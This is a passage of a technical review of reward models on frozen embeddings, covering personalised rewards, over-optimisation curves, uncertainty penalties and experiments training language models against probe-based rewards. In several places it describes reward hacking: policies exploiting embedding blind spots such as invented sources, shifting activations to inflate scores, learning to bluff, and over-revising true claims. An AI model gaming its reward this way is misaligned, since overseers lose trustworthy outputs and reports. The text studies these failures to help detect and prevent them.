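The quality of the shared reward matters more than the choice of method. On TL;DR, Bose and colleagues reported 64.3% for a shared reward on new raters and 66.7% for LoRe. In almost the same test, Cai and colleagues' shared reward reached 68.2%, beating the original LoRe without adapting to individual raters. Comparing against a weak shared reward can therefore easily make personalisation look useful.

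Even with the two newest methods, most of the improvement may come from training a better shared reward rather than from personalisation. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rose only slightly when they went from one basis reward to two, and hardly changed after that. With one basis reward, a rater's single weight can't change the order of the answers unless it is negative, so that model is in effect a shared reward.

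Similarly, variational factorisation had its largest lead over PAL on PRISM, 1.9 points, when newcomers supplied just one choice. Lee and colleagues say the shared basis lets people with little data benefit from everyone else's. That may be right, but one choice reveals very little about a person, and they didn't test giving every newcomer the average weights.

Lee and colleagues also tested the predicted probabilities. On PRISM, their method had an average log loss of 0.635. The shared reward had a log loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing 50% every time. But the shared reward was overconfident, and moving its predictions towards 50% might have given much of the same improvement without any information about the rater. On TL;DR with the larger training set, both models did worse than guessing 50%.

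### Do real people combine the same rewards?

Eldagla and colleagues tested the premise more directly by splitting each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

rᵤ(x, y) = φ(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

The columns of V are the basis rewards, w̄ holds the shared weights, and δᵤ is the deviation for rater u. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves a single shared reward, so any drop in accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed. On 200 raters from Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the noise. The result was the same without the penalty that keeps deviations small, and when only raters with at least 200 comparisons were included.

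In their test with 140 training raters and 60 newcomers, they also froze the shared part and learned a δᵤ for each newcomer from 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices. Adaptation never did better than giving newcomers the shared reward, and with five choices it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

If people have distinct tastes that the method can learn, a reward fitted to one person should predict that person's choices better than a reward fitted to someone else. In perhaps the most telling comparison, this advantage was 40 percentage points for simulated raters with planted tastes, but about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

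The simulated result shows that the method can find personal tastes when they are strong. In another check, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in real PRISM embeddings, and personal rewards reached 88% accuracy while a shared reward reached 57%. But the planted signal was half as long as a typical embedding difference. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component in any one direction would be about 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal would be roughly 32 times as large as that component. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the embedding represents differently.

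The frozen encoder may be part of the problem. Skywork's reward-model training did not separate preferences by rater, which could have weakened the distinctions on which people differ. An experiment by Barreto and colleagues seems to support this. They trained an encoder without rater labels, froze it, and fitted a new final layer for each simulated newcomer. Ten choices per newcomer raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, while features trained with rater labels reached 70.5%. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without rater labels can't capture the differences between people. However, the new layer had 1,024 weights, compared with only 32 for the features trained with labels, so the small gain could equally be due to fitting too many weights to ten choices.

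Barreto and colleagues also expected adaptation to help more with real people than with the reward models used in their place, because each of those models averages over many people's tastes. Results on real raters so far don't support this, but none of them come from tests of the reward-feature model itself.

### A taste that the basis omits

Suppose a new rater cares about humour but no basis reward measures it. The model then predicts 50% for two answers that differ only in humour, just as it would if the embedding didn't represent humour at all. More choices from this rater won't help while the basis stays frozen. But if the embedding represents humour well, the developer can refit the basis with raters who care about humour, without changing the encoder.

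A partial omission also reduces accuracy. The best adapted reward uses the projection of the newcomer's true weight vector onto the directions the basis covers. If embedding differences are equally likely to point in any direction, this reward ranks a pair in the same order as the true reward with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true weight vector and its projection. When the basis captures half of the vector's squared length, θ is 45 degrees and the two rewards agree on only 75% of pairs, even with unlimited choices and no noise.

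Requiring the weights to be non-negative restricts the basis further. Chen and colleagues say that PAL won't generalise to new raters whose ideal points lie outside the region between the prototypes. They suggest adding prototypes as new raters arrive, but leave this for future work.

### Too few choices

A handful of choices can be worse than none. For Barreto and colleagues' simulated newcomers, accuracy rose with the number of choices as follows:

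| Choices per newcomer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (shared reward) | 62.6 |
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

Barreto and colleagues say this is to be expected, because many combinations of 13 tastes can explain a few choices. Their simulation has 2¹³, or 8,192, types of rater, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32. The simulated raters also never made mistakes, so real people would probably need to make more choices.

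Better adaptation methods can reduce the damage but may not remove it. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two reward models built from several expert networks became less accurate after adapting to five simulated PersonalLLM raters, even with 50 choices from each rater.

One safeguard is to start from weights that suit the average rater and move away from them only as evidence builds up. Cai and colleagues also learn the starting point. During training, they split each rater's choices in two, take one gradient step on the smaller part, and measure the loss on the rest. They then adjust the starting weights and the basis so that this step works well across raters, with extra emphasis on those whose loss remains high. Without this procedure, accuracy on new raters in PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%.

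For the tenth of new raters with the lowest accuracy, the method averaged 37.9%, compared with 36.1% without the procedure. Both averages are below chance, which could reflect unusual tastes or just bad luck. If the reward were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for PAL that separates the cost of learning the basis from the cost of fitting a newcomer. It assumes that f is linear, that newcomers come from the same population as the training raters, and that the compared outputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss for newcomers exceeds that of the best possible basis with known weights by at most

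√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

Here D is the size of the embedding, K the number of prototypes, N the number of training raters and m the number of choices from the newcomer. A small basis is appealing because, in the second term, the number of choices needed grows with K and not with D. With a 768-number embedding, the first term falls to 1 only with about 590,000 training raters. The loss in the theorem can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for existing datasets, which have fewer raters. It also compares PAL only with the best basis of the same size, which could still omit what a newcomer cares about.

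### When most raters agree

Adapting the reward to a new rater helps little if most raters want the same thing. In the earlier example of raters who cared about accuracy or length, suppose that 95% belong to the accuracy group. On pairs where the groups disagree, a shared reward is right 84% of the time, and a perfect personal reward would be right 88% of the time. If the groups disagree on only a quarter of all pairs, perfect personal rewards would raise overall accuracy by just one percentage point. Errors in fitting the weights could easily cancel out that gain.

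Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. PAL beat the best earlier reward model on Pick-a-Pic even with one prototype, which cannot represent differences between raters. They blame the way researchers collect preference data. Strict instructions for annotators, and a few people supplying a large share of the choices, can make raters look more alike than they are. To test PAL on raters who disagree, they had to simulate them, by tinting images red or blue and creating groups that preferred each colour. PAL then reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a shared reward.

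That explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where personal weights added nothing even though the answers were deliberately varied. Perhaps a person's tastes change with the topic. Someone might want a religious answer about grief and a short one about cooking, and a fixed set of weights would average over these tastes even if the basis contained all of them.

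## Why the fit can fail under optimisation

Optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Even a reward model that fits ordinary outputs well can fail on these in three ways. First, the embedding may leave out something people care about, so it can get worse without lowering the reward. Second, the training comparisons may vary little along some direction of the embedding, so the head's weight for that direction is little better than a guess. Third, quality may rise almost linearly with a feature within the range of the training data but fall beyond it, as when longer answers are better only up to a point.

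### Blind spots in the embedding

If an embedding records how confident an answer sounds but not whether its sources exist, an answer with real sources and an otherwise identical one with invented sources get the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward because the score discards the difference between them.

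An embedding that omits a quality people value may do little harm on ordinary outputs, where the qualities people like often occur together. It does more harm when the policy can improve what the embedding records only by giving up something it omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several attributes that people value, a limit that forces trade-offs between them, and a proxy that depends on only some of them. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the optimiser could otherwise reduce it further to gain more of a rewarded attribute.

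Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of four attributes, the proxy counts only the first two, and the squares of all four can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
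| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Diversity and well-being fall throughout, but the true value rises at first because the rewarded attributes were scarce. Someone who checked only the first half of the run would conclude that the proxy works. The loss eventually stops because an attribute at zero can't be reduced further to free resources. In other settings, lowering an omitted attribute continues to free resources for the rewarded ones, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss then has no limit.

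The optimisation method also affects how much a blind spot matters. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Outputs with equal scores get the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same as in the reference policy. The same is true of best-of-n, which selects only by score. Neither method would make invented sources more common among answers that sound equally confident. But if 5% of ordinary answers and 30% of the most confident ones contain invented sources, selecting for confidence moves the overall share towards 30%.

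Reinforcement learning in practice may not reach the ideal policy. A policy that drifts towards inventing sources incurs a KL penalty but loses no reward, so the reward model doesn't correct the drift.

Even an embedding that recorded everything people value would not guarantee safety. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this framework to agents that care about all the right attributes and finds that catastrophic proxies can still exist under some conditions. The head must also weigh the attributes correctly, and the training comparisons may not contain enough information for it to learn how.

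### Directions the comparisons hardly cover

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons between outputs that raters find about equally good. In each pair, one feature differs by 1 and another by 0.1, and the two differences vary independently. In logistic regression, each comparison adds p(1 − p)x² to the information about a feature's weight, where x is the difference in that feature and p is the probability of the choice. With p near one half, the total is about 1,000 × 0.25 × 1² = 250 for the first weight and 2.5 for the second. The standard error is one over the square root of the information, so it is about 0.06 for the first weight and 0.63 for the second.

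On another pair like these, the error in the second weight hardly matters, because it changes the score difference by only 0.1 × 0.63 ≈ 0.06. But if a policy learns to move three units along the second feature, the error in the score difference grows to about 1.9, enough to turn an even choice into a predicted preference of 87%. Held-out accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the held-out pairs have the same narrow range.

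For a linear head, the general formula for the standard error of a reward difference is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here z is the embedding difference between the two new outputs, and the sum is over the embedding differences d in the training data. The uncertainty grows in proportion to the length of z, and fastest in directions where the training pairs hardly differed.

The developer would need 100,000 comparisons of the same kind to reduce the second weight's error to 0.06. But ten near-even comparisons in which the second feature differed by 1 would give as much information about its weight as the original thousand.

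Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They assume that the true reward is linear in a fixed embedding of D numbers, and that the developer trains only the weights on top. Their theory therefore fits frozen encoders better than it fits the fully fine-tuned models used in most large systems. With n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

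√((ŵ − w)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((D + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here w is the vector of true weights, Σ is the average of d dᵀ over the training comparisons, and λ is a small positive number. B is an upper bound on the length of w, γ is smaller when rewards can be more extreme, and C is a constant.

When λ is negligible, the left-hand side is the typical error in the score differences of the training pairs, so the theorem guarantees accuracy on pairs like those in the training data. For a new embedding difference z, the developer must multiply the bound by √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z). This factor can be very large when z points in a direction that the training data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the same factor to find the pairs whose embedding differences past comparisons cover worst, and having raters judge those next.

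### Optimising a cautious estimate

Errors in the weights are as likely to make the head underrate an output as overrate it, but optimisation favours the outputs it overrates. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic estimator. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weight vector within the error bound would give it, then picks the policy with the highest score. For a linear head, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated reward that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate.

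Continue the example with true weights of (0.3, 0) and fitted weights of (0.3, 0.63), so the second weight is one standard error too high. Output A is three units ahead of an ordinary answer on the first feature, and output B is three units ahead on the second:

| Output | True reward | Fitted reward | Standard error | Fitted reward minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
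| B | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

The ordinary estimate ranks B first, although B is worth nothing, while the cautious estimate ranks A first. But if the second weight really were 0.63, B would be the better output and the cautious estimate would wrongly rank it below A.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible outputs in which the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. The pessimistic estimator's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This guarantee is useful only if the training data cover the outputs of the best policy, because the pessimistic estimator can't be used to find good directions that the data leave unexplored.

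Comparisons give information only about differences between scores, so a developer should measure uncertainty relative to some reference output. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two outputs with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second coordinate but not the first, so the uncertainty in either score can be arbitrarily large even when the difference is well determined. They suggest subtracting a common embedding from the training data before computing the penalty.

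Some practical methods compute uncertainty from a single output's embedding rather than from a difference between embeddings. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes a Bayesian linear head on fixed embeddings that applies the formula √(zᵀH⁻¹z) in this way. If much of the embedding depends only on the prompt, the penalty may differ little between answers to the same prompt.

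In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) subtract reference answers but build the coverage matrix from individual embeddings instead of differences. A feature that varies between prompts but never within a pair would then look well covered, although the comparisons contain no information about its weight. They report that their uncertainty estimate nevertheless tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards in a synthetic test.

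The Bayesian linear head did best in most of *RewardUQ*'s tests, which scored accuracy and confidence together. But methods that kept the encoder fixed did much better when the encoder had already been trained as a reward model. On ordinary pretrained Qwen3 models, they fell behind methods that also trained the encoder. The study did not optimise policies against any of these rewards, so it is unclear how much protection the better estimates would provide.

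A developer must also decide how large the penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for rewards with a normal distribution, mean μ and variance σ²:

cautious reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty on drift. Lowering β makes the rule penalise uncertainty more. With β = 1, output B's cautious reward is 1.9 − 3.6/2 = 0.1 and A's is about 0.9, so A wins. With β = 4, B scores 1.45 and still wins. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both penalties only for simplicity, and a developer could choose a harsher uncertainty penalty.

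Many systems estimate the variance by training several heads and measuring how much their predictions differ. With five heads, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues. Heads on the same frozen encoder also all lack any information the encoder doesn't capture, so their predictions can be identical and still wrong.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual outputs more directly. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the internal features of a fixed reward model. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract its error from the reward. They tested this with an existing reward model from OpenAssistant, choosing among up to 512 responses to questions with known answers. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, first at the best n and then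 at n = 512:

| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty clearly reduces over-optimisation. But Yu and colleagues trained the small network on school maths, and outside that domain, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. Much of the penalty's benefit there came from relying less on a poor reward model, not just from separating good unusual responses from bad ones.

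### Noise alone causes no decline

The proxy's imperfect correlation with the truth is not enough on its own to cause over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy and gold scores for one prompt follow a joint normal distribution, with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The proxy then orders about 70% of random pairs the same way as the gold score, which is similar to how often the better reward models match real choices.

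The highest proxy score averages 1.54 among 10 independent samples, 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000. Because the average gold score is 0.6 times the proxy score, selection improves the gold score by 0.92, 1.50 and 1.94 standard deviations. The selected output keeps getting better as the number of samples grows, although the proxy score increasingly overstates its quality.

Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the average gold reward always rises with the proxy. Their experiments showed a decline, so they conclude that something else must have been happening. One possibility is that the noise is occasionally very large. The highest proxy scores would then come almost entirely from errors, and the gain from selection could shrink back towards zero.

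### When the relation bends

Now suppose that an output with proxy score s has an average gold score of

0.6s − 0.15s²

The slope at s = 0 is 0.6, as before, but the curve peaks at s = 2 and then falls. Answer length might behave like this. Among ordinary answers, longer ones tend to contain more useful detail, so a linear head gives length a positive weight. Beyond some point, extra length is padding, but the head still gives longer answers higher scores.

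The next table compares the two relations. KL is the divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy, and both gold columns show the average gain over a random output:

| n | KL | Average highest proxy score | Gold gain, straight relation | Gold gain, bent relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.50 |
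| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 0.22 |

With the bent relation, the gain peaks at about 0.71 when n is around 35. After that, more sampling makes the selected output worse, although its proxy score keeps rising.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect this. If the gold score followed the curve exactly, the proxy would order two outputs wrongly only when their proxy scores added up to more than 4, which happens in about 0.2% of random pairs. A reward model with 99.8% accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore lose more than two-thirds of its best gain at n = 10,000.

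Uncertainty estimates from a linear head would not reliably detect this downturn either. They assume a linear relation and measure only how well the data determine its slope. If the training pairs vary widely along this direction, the estimated error stays small even where the curve has turned down. A more flexible head could learn the bend, but only if the training data included enough outputs beyond the peak.

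### Over-optimisation curves

The divergence of best-of-n in the table comes from an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be an output's rank in the reference policy's score distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs gives the divergence, provided that ties are negligible. The divergence grows only logarithmically with n, so 1,000 samples give a divergence of about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms).

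Gao and colleagues used this formula to measure how the gold reward changes with optimisation. They found that these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold gain = α√KL − β × KL

reinforcement learning: gold gain = √KL × (α − β log √KL)

In these formulas α and β are fitted constants, and β no longer refers to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve was chosen using runs with n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when tested up to n = 60,000.

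The bent relation, 0.6s − 0.15s², helps to explain the shape of the best-of-n curve. When n is large, the highest of n standard normal scores is roughly √(2 log n), or about √(2KL). Substituting this for s gives 0.85√KL − 0.30KL, which has the same form as the curve. Gao and colleagues also attribute the decline mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold reward fell. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from optimisation because they started better, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as that of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this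 may depend on their training settings.

They also estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If the constants stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance √KL, the final gold reward rises by β√KL × log k. Retraining counters the decline because each new reward model is trained on outputs like those the policy now produces, but it does not remove the loss due to noise.

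Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best achievable gain is of order √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

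Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the outputs relevant. The proof gives two separate limits on the gain:

1. **The KL budget.** Raising the average of a normal distribution by Δ requires a divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). A policy with budget K can therefore gain at most σ√(2K).
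2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons provide no information about any other output, whose expected reward is just the average. The best a policy can do is to find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant outputs in the data, which gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Together they give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons, and whether or not the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that achieve a gain of the same order as the limit. They compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) outputs, which ranks the whole set, and then select from the top of the ranking.

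For example, if p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the data support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 4.5σ. The formula describes the best possible use of the data, so the gain it gives levels off and never falls. The actual gain falls when the proxy overrates unfamiliar outputs instead of treating them as average.

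Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used it to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the two larger proxies, the line in √log M explained 98.9% and 97.2%. It still explained 95–96% when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation to the ideal KL-penalised policy.

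These results show convincingly that the benefit of more comparisons diminishes quickly, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit used only ten reward models, and the two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range. Finding the best n also required the gold reward, which a developer would not have. All the labels came from a model, and none of the tests trained a policy.

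The theory also explains the experiment less directly than the fits suggest. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, and if rewards were independent, comparisons on other prompts would help only where the same outputs were relevant again. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a simplified measure of how well preferences generalise across prompts, but they do not derive it from what a reward model learns.

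### What carries over to frozen encoders

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues all fine-tuned their proxies, and Aouad and colleagues state that they trained every parameter. Their fitted constants, and the KL at which the gold reward peaked, therefore can't be assumed to hold for a small head on a frozen encoder. The benefit of a larger proxy may not carry over either, because a larger frozen encoder doesn't necessarily capture more of what people value.

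The formula for the KL of best-of-n carries over because it depends only on n. The limit from the KL budget also carries over if gold rewards are roughly normal, because it applies to any policy. The limit from the data may not, because a head on an embedding can apply what it learns from some outputs to others. If the true reward is linear in the embedding and the comparisons cover every relevant direction, Zhu and colleagues' theorem implies that the weights keep improving with more data. In that case, the gain can exceed that of the best compared output, and the √log M ceiling does not apply.

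A blind spot has the opposite effect. Suppose the best possible head on a frozen embedding has a correlation of 0.6 with the gold reward. In the normal example, best-of-1,000 can then gain at most 1.94 standard deviations, however many comparisons the developer collects. Fine-tuning the encoder could raise the correlation by adding the missing information. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, extra data helped the frozen model much less than the fine-tuned one. Extra comparisons may therefore stop helping sooner with a frozen encoder than Aouad and colleagues' curves suggest.

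Freezing the encoder makes poor coverage easier to monitor. Because the embedding doesn't change, a developer can compute the matrix H once and check during optimisation how far the policy's outputs have moved into directions that the comparisons hardly covered. Collecting new comparisons in those directions would then improve the weights used to score those outputs.

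## Experiments that optimise against frozen-feature rewards

A few studies have trained language models against rewards computed from frozen features. Most of these rewards predict something researchers can check, such as whether a claim is true or a program works. This makes over-optimisation easier to detect, but the results may not apply to rewards fitted to human preferences.

### Rewarding a model for fixing false claims

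Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model, state fewer falsehoods. They gave it about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked them with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims, rejected 23% and reached no verdict on the rest.

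The researchers used these labels to train probes, which are heads that read a network's internal states (its activations). One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the policy gets a separate prompt and must keep, retract or correct the claim.

Gemini also graded over 600,000 revisions by the original Gemma. Two further probes learned to predict those grades, and they supply the reward. The reward is at most 0.95 for a correction, at most 0.65 for a retraction because retractions are easier, and zero for keeping a flagged claim. The original Gemma also screens out revisions that are unreadable or vague.

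After 360 training steps, and with each revision chosen as the best of 32, the number of false claims fell by 58%:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Revisions inserted while the policy writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Net effect of the revisions themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

Most of the improvement comes from inserting each revision before the policy continues, which leads it to write fewer falsehoods in the rest of the answer. The policy also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64. The original Gemma with the same probes and inserted revisions already achieves a fall of about 31%, so reinforcement learning accounts for a little under half of the total fall. Best-of-32 adds very little, since the detailed results imply a fall of about 57% with a single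 revision.

The last row of the table combines a benefit and a harm. Per answer, the policy successfully revises about 3.1 false claims but also revises 0.9 true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. The original Gemma left 29–44% of such claims alone, but the trained policy almost never does, probably because keeping a flagged claim earns no reward. More accurate reward probes would not help, because their output doesn't affect the reward when the policy keeps a claim.

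Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using the grader the probes imitate, Gemini with web search, would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much.

The experiments showed little sign of over-optimisation. When the probes were used to select among the original Gemma's revisions, Gemini's grades kept improving up to 256 samples. Selecting from 256 samples allows a KL divergence of at most log 256, or about 5.5 nats. At that sample size, the probes beat Gemma's own written grades as a selection method by nearly 15 percentage points.

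The evidence from the training runs is less clear. The share of correctly flagged claims that the policy fixed or retracted rose from 17% to about 56% at step 300, then slipped to 52% at step 360, falling in all three runs. Corrections kept increasing, but retractions fell by more. The drop may not be over-optimisation, because the researchers were adjusting the reward to steer the policy towards 60% corrections. Prasad and colleagues say that in this case the policy could learn the intended behaviour more easily than evade the probes, and that longer optimisation might change this.

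Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a mistake it makes consistently would count as a success. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which reduces this risk. But the labels are still a model's judgements of fact, and people might not prefer an answer interrupted by repeated retractions.

### Why the reward reads a frozen copy

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy itself, the reward would be

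r = w · φ_θ(x, y)

where θ stands for the policy's weights, which change at every step. Training could then change an answer's score without changing a word of it. Suppose the head's weights are (2, 0) and an answer has the embedding (1, 1), so it scores 2. If the policy's activations for the same text drift to (1.5, 1), the score rises to 3. With a frozen copy, the score stays at 2 and only a different answer can raise it. The policy can still find answers that the head overrates, so freezing removes one way to cheat but not the other.

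Standard policy-gradient methods treat the reward as a fixed number and only make high-scoring answers more probable, so they don't directly push the activations towards higher scores. But the activations still change as the weights are updated, and a head fitted to the old activations may become unreliable.

The frozen copy adds a forward pass for every output. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) found that scoring a programming answer this way took about 319 milliseconds, compared with 533 milliseconds for the policy's own update.

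Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained policy's activations. If they do, a second model would not be needed after training. With best-of-32 sampling, the policy fixed and retracted claims at almost the same rates whichever model's activations the probes used.

The policy's activations may hardly have changed, which would make this result less reassuring. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that several models trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to those of the original models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The study excluded these models from its main analysis because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

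*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff. A probe fitted to the original model's activations predicted whether a problem's answer could be derived. In six runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, the probe still had an AUC of 0.90–0.95 (the chance that it scores a random problem of one kind above a random problem of the other).

The scores had shifted, however. In ten other collapsed runs, underivable problems had average scores between 2 and 13. The original cutoff counted any score above zero as "derivable", so it would misclassify a typical underivable problem. The probe was not the reward in these runs, so training was not selecting for outputs that the probe would misclassify.

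### A weak probe can be a useful reward

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a policy to write coding puzzles that another model, the solver, could learn from. They counted a puzzle as useful if the solver solved it in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new puzzle takes a lot of compute, so they trained a probe on a frozen Qwen3.5-4B model to predict which puzzles would be useful. The probe was weak, with a balanced accuracy (which gives useful and other puzzles equal weight) of only 65%.

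Training against this probe nevertheless raised the share of useful puzzles from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by running a 3-billion-parameter solver. Training on real solver results raised it only to 14.0% and needed 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 for the probe. Perhaps the probe helped because it gave every valid puzzle a graded score, while the real result was a noisy yes or no.

Part of the gain came from a penalty on puzzles whose code failed to run, not from the probe. The share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid puzzles, the useful share rose from about 15% to 22%, but it hardly changed when real solver results were the reward.

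Accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide to which probes would work well in training. If a probe gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes, the policy has little to learn from, so Wolf and colleagues measured the variance of each probe's rewards on the untrained policy's outputs. Across 12 probes, this variance had a correlation of 0.74 with the rise in reward during short training runs. The correlation was strong among the six probes for maths problems but absent among the six for coding puzzles, so they use variance only to rule out probes where it is very low. They measured the rise in the proxy reward, not in the number of useful puzzles.

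The policy succeeded, but its puzzles became less varied. After training, about 74% were about sorting and ordering, up from 32% before. A reward that scores each puzzle separately can't detect this repetition, however much information its embedding contains about each one.

### Good rankings and a late decline

A reward model can keep ranking outputs well while the policy trained against it gets worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Unlocking the Critic* with a critic, a network that learns to predict from a full or partial answer whether the answer will be correct. They trained all of its weights on about 563,000 maths answers checked by a program, then froze it and used it as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy, with no KL penalty. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward stays fixed and the policy changes, although the critic was fully trained rather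 than a small head on an untouched encoder.

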